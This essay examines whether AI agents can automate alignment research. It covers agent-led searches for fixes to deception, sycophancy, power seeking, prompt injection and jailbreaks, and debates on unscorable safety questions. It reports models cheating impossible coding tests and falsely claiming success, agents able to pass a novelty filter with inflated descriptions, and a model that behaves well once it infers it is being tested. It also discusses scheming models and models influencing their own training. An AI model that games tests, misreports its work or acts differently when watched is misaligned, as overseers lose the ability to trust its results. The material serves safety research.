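Using several benchmarks seems to have been important. When the team scored agents on only one prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% on a second and −12% on a third, though it did close 69% on the held-out benchmark. A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a clearer result. Three eight-agent teams each worked on a different benchmark, and on average each team's winning method brought almost no improvement on the tests that team had not used.

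The check on general abilities was fairly loose because it had so few test questions that it rejected only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, and five of them fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The abstract of the version titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes the methods as "largely preserving" general capability, which fits these results better than the original "preserving".

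### Comparisons with human ideas

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the human ideas closed an average of 20%. But this compares the best of more than 150 agent attempts with the average of six human ideas. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

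The human researchers also could not see a score and then revise their ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They add that each winning score is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

Audits of lower-ranked methods suggest that first place may mean little. For two faults, the team audited four methods from different points in the ranking. Lower scores are safer:

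| | Untrained model | Lowest-ranked method | 10th percentile | Near the middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The benchmarks separated bad methods from decent ones, but the winners did about as well in the audits as methods from the middle of the ranking. Four methods per fault are too few to show that this holds generally, but we would expect it if luck or a close fit to the benchmarks decided much of the order near the top.

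The best agent method for deception was also close to the best human idea. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. The agent added pairs of examples that differ only in whether a planted statement is true. For instance, the model learns to correct a document that gives Australia's capital as Sydney, and to continue normally when the document gives it as Canberra. A model that contradicted every document would fail on half of these examples. The added pairs are a sensible refinement, but the basic approach had been in the literature for years.

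The August study also included a test on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result, which used only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent worked directly with the large model, so its method did not have to carry over from a small one, as it had to in the earlier production trial. But the agent chose its data using the same kind of audit used to measure the 65%, and that audit covered only the ten faults.

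### Convergence on published methods

The agents in the second study mostly used one approach for each fault. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which makes the better of two answers more probable and the worse one less probable. Both approaches are standard in the literature. But on two other faults, the agents switched to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it scored better.

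Converging can be the right choice if one approach works best, and there is some evidence that the agents chose well on sycophancy. In separate runs, Chen, Wen and Kirchner allowed only ordinary training on example answers, and the best method closed no more than 6% of the gap. When they also let the agents train the model towards the responses it gave when it wasn't under pressure, the best method closed 19%, compared with 26% when the agents could use any approach. There was only one run of each kind, and none shows whether an approach the agents never tried would have done better.

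Starting from more varied ideas did not help either. For jailbreaks, the team compared groups of five agents that started with no human idea, one shared human idea, or five different ones, and ran seven groups of each kind. The groups with five ideas began with more variety than those with one (1.9 bits of entropy versus 1.5), but lost this advantage within about 20 methods. In the second half of the search, entropy was near 0.4 bits in all three kinds of group, which is roughly the value when ten of the last eleven methods belong to one family. The final scores were similar, with the groups without human ideas slightly ahead.

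This seems to contradict the first study, in which assigned directions helped a lot. The jailbreak result is better supported because the team repeated it seven times. But the problems also differed in how well published methods worked. The faults in the second study had standard fixes that the agents could improve, so converging on them did little harm. For training with a weak teacher, the best published method the researchers tried had recovered less than a quarter of the gap. Variety may be more valuable when the obvious approaches work badly, though neither study tested this.

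### Training only on surprising ideas

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tested whether a filter could push the agents towards less predictable methods. They had model judges rate each idea from 1 to 100 for surprise, meaning how unlikely a researcher who knew the literature would be to think of it. The judges could search the web and had to name the earlier papers they used for comparison. On this scale:

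- 21 to 40 is an obvious combination of standard techniques;
- 41 to 60 is a less obvious adaptation, where most solid but incremental publications fall;
- 61 to 80 is a combination or component that most researchers would not think to try.

The 30 human ideas averaged 42. A matching sample of the agents' ideas averaged 33, and the agents' winning methods for the same seven faults averaged 36. So the judges found the typical agent idea more predictable than the typical human one.

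The team then repeated the search for sycophancy and power seeking with one change. Before an agent could train a model, a judge running on Claude Sonnet 5 had to rate the proposal above 60 for surprise. A rejected proposal used up one round, but the agent could submit as many proposals as it liked. The benchmarks, the checks on general abilities and the computing budget for each method stayed the same.

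| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise: human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Surprise: winner without the filter | 39 | 42 |
| Surprise: winner with the filter | 64 | 66 |
| Gap closed on benchmarks without the filter | 23% | 41% |
| Gap closed on benchmarks with the filter | 34% | 41% |
| Audits, compared with the winner without the filter | less safe | much safer |

The filter raised the winners' surprise scores well above those of the human ideas. The benchmark score improved on sycophancy and stayed the same on power seeking. In the audits, the surprising method for power seeking was much safer than the conventional winner in conversations of one, three and five turns. The surprising method for sycophancy did worse than the conventional winner and was only slightly safer than the untrained model.

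The design partly explains the higher surprise scores, because the filter let through only ideas rated above 60. With unlimited submissions, an agent could pass by finding a better idea or by describing an ordinary one more impressively, and model judges are unreliable at recognising novelty. The filter did not directly test similarity to earlier work, but the winners' dissimilarity scores also rose, from 47 to 57 on sycophancy and from 47 to 69 on power seeking. Those scores also came from model judges, so they are weak evidence that the ideas were more novel.

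One filtered run per fault is enough to show that a demand for surprise need not ruin a search, but not that it helps. On sycophancy, the filtered run finished 11 points ahead, but the search without the filter later reached 26%, cutting the lead to 8 points. In another experiment on the same fault, Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared four versions of the agents' set-up, which scored from 17% to 29%, and found that repeating a single version changed its score by more than the versions differed from each other. A lead of 8 or 11 points could therefore easily be luck. The audits don't settle the question either, because one improvement and one decline is the most likely outcome if the filter had no effect and each result was equally likely to go either way.

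We also can't infer much about the typical surprising idea from the winners. Each filtered search involved training and scoring more than 100 methods, so the best could be good even if most were worse than conventional methods.

The two surprising winners illustrate how hard it is to recognise a novel idea. The judges gave them nearly the same surprise rating, and both did at least as well on the benchmarks as the conventional winners. But in a further test, which nobody had used to choose the methods, one made its model much safer in new situations, while the other did little better than no training at all. A laboratory that relied on the surprise ratings and the benchmarks would have accepted both.

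More runs would be fairly cheap. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model calls, so a run with five agents working for 48 hours costs just under $1,000. Ten runs with the filter and ten without would cost about $20,000 per fault, plus the computing time for training and audits.

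## Alignment questions that no benchmark can score

In Anthropic's studies, agents could search for ways to reduce deception because someone had already written tests for it. Many questions in alignment research have no such test. Suppose a developer lists twelve ways in which a new model could cause a disaster, tests for each one, and finds nothing. These results don't establish that the safety argument is complete, because the model might cause a disaster in a way the developer didn't list.

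Researchers can also pick the wrong concept. They might define honesty as never stating a falsehood and train a model until it meets that definition. The model could still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell, and it would get a perfect score. It is also unclear how far evidence from today's models carries over to stronger ones. A lie detector that works now may fail on a later model, and nobody can check until that model exists.

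In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In the first, they check whether a number goes up. The second, "normal science", takes more judgement, but experiments and mathematics correct many of the mistakes. In the third, conceptual research such as philosophy or futurism, people judge answers mostly by thinking about them, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record much weaker here than in the other two. Alignment research includes all three kinds, and the questions above are largely conceptual.

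### The UK AI Security Institute's argument

A leading plan for aligning very powerful AI is to have each generation of agents work out how to align the next. The agents and their human colleagues produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation isn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agents. They then help assess their own successors, and people do less of the work with each generation.

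Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that this could go wrong even if no agent ever schemes. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Nobody can safely measure whether a powerful model is aligned by deploying it where it could do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers have to measure proxies, such as honesty tests or signals from inside the model.
2. Someone must then judge what each proxy implies about the real model, and combine many such judgements into one estimate.
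3. Human judgement is systematically flawed on these tasks. Agents that learn from human feedback will pick up the flaws, and human reviewers will tend not to notice.
4. In most fields, later work exposes mistakes like these. In alignment, a developer may discover the mistake by deploying a misaligned model.
5. Agents therefore have to do these tasks well the first time, and training them on human approval isn't enough to achieve that.

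The third step is the most open to dispute. A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to judge. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues use examples from the history of science to argue that research is often harder to judge. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium thought to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to give it up. This example shows that a whole field can be wrong for decades, but not how often alignment researchers are wrong.

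Tasks that look mechanical can also involve judgements that can't be checked. For example, an agent running a safety test decides which behaviours to look for, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and what to report. So a laboratory can't simply give the checkable work to agents and leave the judgements to people.

### Why reviewers may miss more

Human researchers make mistakes too, but one reason to expect worse from agents is that training on human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose an agent's drafts contain 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. They catch 87.5 of the 100 errors overall. If training then removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, 4.5 obvious errors and 8 subtle ones remain, and reviewers will catch fewer than half of these.

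The reviewers still miss fewer errors than before, about 6.6 instead of 12.5, so selection alone hasn't made the research worse. But anyone who assumes that review still catches seven errors in eight will be overconfident. And if the agent writes twice as many drafts, the reviewers will again miss more than 12.5 errors. This calculation also leaves out the possibility that training teaches the agent to make new, more persuasive errors.

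There is some evidence that current models hide failure. Bowkis and colleagues note that, on coding tasks that testers had made impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. The testers could detect this because they knew that every reported success was false, but nobody has such knowledge about an open alignment question. However, the experts who reviewed Claude's two papers on unpublished research questions in 2026 found serious flaws in both, so agents' errors were not yet especially hard to spot. The padded results in Epoch AI's invention test were harder to spot from the write-ups alone.

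Agents may also make errors that reviewers don't expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The tested model reads the name, infers that it is being tested, and behaves well. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, and a reviewer who reads only the paper would see a reassuring result. The mistake is trivial to fix once someone notices it, but subtler leaks could be harder to find, since models can identify a text's author from clues that people overlook.

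A method for aligning superhuman AI might rest on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns that a model has picked up from vast amounts of data. Reviewers would then have no way to tell a novel idea from an error. In mathematics, people can accept a proof that nobody has read in full if the theorem is stated precisely and Lean has checked the proof. Arguments that a model is safe usually can't be checked this way, because their claims aren't stated precisely and no software can verify them.

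### Ten studies with the same flaw

The remaining reason is that agents' errors may be correlated, which matters when a safety assessment combines many studies. If each of ten studies has a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. A 5% chance of a shared flaw that makes every study wrong raises this to at least one in 20.

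The effect on a decision is easier to see with a starting estimate. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is misaligned. Each study always finds an aligned model safe, and wrongly finds a misaligned one safe 10% of the time. In the last column, half of that 10% comes from the shared flaw:

| Studies that find the model safe | Chance it is misaligned, independent errors | Chance it is misaligned, shared flaw |
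|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.025% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 1 in 40 billion | 1.2% |

If the studies share a flaw, the developer learns nearly everything they can from the first two, and a hundred more of the same kind would leave the risk at 1.2%. One study that used a different method, with the same error rate but without the flaw, would reduce the risk to about 0.12%. An automated laboratory can easily produce a hundred more studies of the same kind, but it may have trouble producing one that avoids the flaw.

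The flaw could come from agents that share weights and training data, from biases that human reviewers have in common, or from an assumption behind the research. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how a model's persona explains its behaviour. A flaw can also appear suddenly. If the next generation of agents learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't will fail at once.

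Checking pairs of studies for correlated errors can miss dependence among three or more. Suppose three studies are each wrong half the time, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Any two of them look independent, yet all three are wrong together 25% of the time, rather than the 12.5% expected if all their errors were independent. A developer could keep the dependencies simple by relying on a few key papers, but if an agent picks the papers, the developer has to trust its choice.

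Results from 2026 suggest that different models' outputs are substantially correlated. Asking ten models for scientific hypotheses instead of one added little variety, and agents built on Claude and GPT models failed in much the same ways on one unpublished question. Neither result measures how often two models make the same mistake about safety, which a developer would need to know.

### Wentworth's worry and Demski's proposals

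The alignment researcher John Wentworth described a similar danger in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), which argues that the field pays too much attention to scheming. In the path to disaster Wentworth considers most typical, a company builds AI that can speed up research and asks it how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first but is wrong in ways that are hard to see. The company can't safely test the answer, so it goes ahead, believing it has solved the problem. Checking that the AI isn't scheming would not help, because an honest AI can also be wrong.

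Wentworth expects little from asking the AI to criticise its own proposal, because arguments that would convince a particular team are much easier to find than real solutions. If a search turns up 100 convincing wrong arguments for every right one, a team that accepts the first convincing argument will be wrong about 99% of the time. The seriousness of this problem depends heavily on that ratio, which Wentworth doesn't estimate.

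Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, finds this plausible and suggests in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) that safety researchers should help make models better reasoners. Demski wants models that apply their values even when they write code, carry knowledge between contexts, choose a valid step over a convenient conclusion, and identify what they don't know. One possible source of ideas is logical induction, a method with formal guarantees for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Demski calls all of this conjectural.

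If a model answered "I don't know" instead of offering a convincing guess, a larger share of its proposals would be good ideas. But it might also leave out a novel idea to which it assigned a 5% chance of being right. For research, it would be better if the model proposed the idea and included the 5% estimate.

One commenter objected that slop is just what an AI produces when it doesn't work very well, so such an AI should also give bad advice about improving itself and be less dangerous. Demski replied that developers can quickly test whether a change improves a model and discard it if it doesn't, but they learn about its long-term effects much later. Results from 2026 fit this fairly well, since agents did much better on alignment problems with a score than on open-ended research questions.

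Demski's evidence from mathematics is now out of date, however. In early 2025, the models' proofs tended to assume what they were supposed to prove, and Demski doubted that scaling up current methods would be enough. AI systems have since proved many open conjectures. But mathematics has a proof checker, so this success is weak evidence about subjects where a convincing answer earns the same reward as a correct one.

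### Evaluating the output or the process

Someone who can't judge an answer may still be able to judge how it was produced. Carlsmith explains that a reader can evaluate a string theory textbook by checking its claims (output-focused evaluation) or by looking at the authors' reputations and the peer review (process-focused evaluation). People usually do some of both. For example, a detective believes a suspect's detailed alibi partly because an ordinary person would struggle to invent so much consistent detail, so the same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

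Human researchers get much of their process evidence with little effort, because they usually have good reason to think that a colleague is trying to do honest work. With AI, someone has to collect it. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three, they can train a model on level one and test it on level two, which gives some indication of how it will do on level three. Tools that show what a model is trying to do would provide another kind of evidence. A scheming model could fake the first kind and perhaps the second.

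Process evidence is weakest for unusual ideas, because the same process produces novel ideas and low-probability errors. A system might get 950 of 1,000 graded questions right, but only eight of the 20 on which its answer contradicted most experts. For its next claim that contradicts most experts, the relevant success rate would be 40%, not 95%. With only 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

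### Replies to the pessimists

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), Joshua Clymer answers Wentworth by comparing agents with the human researchers they would replace, who are also biased and somewhat sycophantic. Clymer argues that a developer who relies on agents is no worse off if the agents are no more biased or sycophantic than those researchers. The society of 936 agents gives this some support, since its agents often misread null results, as people do, and some corrected their own claims.

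Even so, agents with the same error rate as people could be riskier, since a thousand copies of one researcher would share that researcher's blind spots. Matching people may also not be enough if other AI research speeds up more than alignment research does. A commenter on Carlsmith's LessWrong essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that developers can ultimately judge AI capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, and can try again after a failure. Capabilities research may therefore be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment.

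Clymer's more ambitious claim is that truth-seeking can generalise from work that people can grade to work they can't. Developers would train agents on questions about which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and reward them for responding well to evidence. The graders would need to recognise good reasoning without having to know the answer. To test this, developers could train agents on data from before 2020 and see whether they forecast later events better than people did, or rediscover important results. The test could also show how many of the agents' unusual claims turned out to be true.

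A commenter objected that an agent may be able to tell original research from work that people know how to grade, and may behave differently on the two. Hiding the difference from the agent could require withholding so much knowledge that it would no longer be very useful. Bowkis and colleagues give little weight to models having become good writers, because people can judge writing and so could train models for it directly.

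The most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic. Jan Leike, who works on alignment there, told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike is generally more optimistic than before. But he reports little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, even though Anthropic's research on supervising stronger models focused on such tasks for much of 2025. His best guess is that the tasks for which the team had correct labels don't benefit from reasoning, so the team's techniques had nothing to improve. The lack of progress is discouraging for Clymer's proposal, but it is a poor test of the proposal if Leike's guess is right.

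Leike suggests that agents start with the parts of alignment research that already have a score, such as training a strong model on a weak one's labels. If they find a method that reliably draws correct answers out of a stronger model, it could be used to filter ideas on the questions that have no score. Carlsmith similarly hopes that automated experiments will improve how people evaluate conceptual work. Anthropic's agents raised the performance gap recovered quickly, which suggests that the search for such a method could also move quickly.

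But researchers can compute that score only where somebody already knows the correct labels. A method that works on chat preferences might not work on safety arguments, and researchers can't use the same score to check. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may eventually design the scores themselves, and a flaw in one would then affect all the research that optimised for it. In an interview that Tom Reed recorded in June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the paper, said more generally that nobody has a strong argument that the companies' approach will work.

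Leike also suggests having models try many ideas and replicate the most interesting findings many times. This would remove lucky results but do little about a flaw that every replication shares.

### What the remedies do to a rare correct idea

One proposed remedy is to split a hard question into parts that people can judge more easily. To assess a model's safety, reviewers might ask how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the model being assessed. Bowkis and colleagues think this is useful as long as the parts are easier than the whole, but some parts will still need judgement. Existing methods also have no good way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are correlated. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of average crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however small the parts.

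Splitting an argument into steps for review can disadvantage a correct idea that most reviewers reject. If an argument has 20 sound steps and reviewers accept each with a probability of 95%, they accept the whole argument only 36% of the time. If one of those steps contradicts what they believe and they accept it only 10% of the time, that falls to about 4%. But splitting also requires reviewers to identify the step they reject. If that step is a lemma or a prediction, someone can test it, and the idea may still be accepted. Using model judges for the steps would not solve the problem, since they have been unreliable at telling sound research plans from weak ones.

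In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides between them, ideally by examining only the one point that settles the dispute. Debate gives unpopular ideas a better chance than a vote does. If each of nine independent reviewers has a 10% chance of seeing that an idea is right, a majority will see it about once in 1,100 cases, but at least one reviewer will see it 61% of the time. A debate lets that reviewer make the case. Clymer's plan to combine the answers of a "parliament" of AI advisers could lose such ideas unless it also reported the minority view.

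Debate gives wrong ideas an advocate too, and the better arguer may win even when wrong. If the disputed point is a matter of judgement, a judge who shares the common prejudice will probably still decide against the rare idea. Two copies of one model may also overlook the same flaw.

Accurate forecasts can make an idea more credible even if no one finds it persuasive. Before an experiment, each agent states the probability of every outcome, and researchers check over many experiments whether the agents are calibrated. Suppose reviewers give an unusual theory a 1% chance of being right. The theory gives a particular result a 70% probability, while the accepted view gives it 10%. If the result occurs, the theory's chance of being right rises to about 7%. A second independent success of the same kind raises it to 33%, and a third to 78%. A wrong theory would usually fail at least one of the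 three tests.

This works only if the theories disagree about an experiment that somebody can run now. Two theories that make the same predictions for today's models and differ only about stronger ones will get identical scores. Bowkis and colleagues hope that training agents to predict the results of alignment experiments might teach them to predict whether a model will scheme after deployment. But they warn that an agent trained to predict the results of honesty tests learns no more about honesty than the tests measure.

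They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new papers, which are scored by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. Reviewers would have less to read and fewer correlations to account for. But if 99 papers agree and only the hundredth is right, an agent could still predict 99% of the conclusions from a summary that ignores the hundredth.

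Resolution, a research organisation that Irving and others founded in 2026, is betting that theory will be a better filter for automated research. Its founders consider a proof worth a thousand experiments. A proof would protect an unpopular idea very well, since a valid proof stays valid however reviewers vote. Reviewers would still have to judge whether its assumptions hold for a real model.

Researchers could compare these remedies on questions that experts can answer and the reviewers can't, or on finished research that the models haven't seen. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them with an agent's help. That would measure how many errors get through. If the organisers also included correct results that most experts at first rejected, they could measure how many of those each remedy discards.
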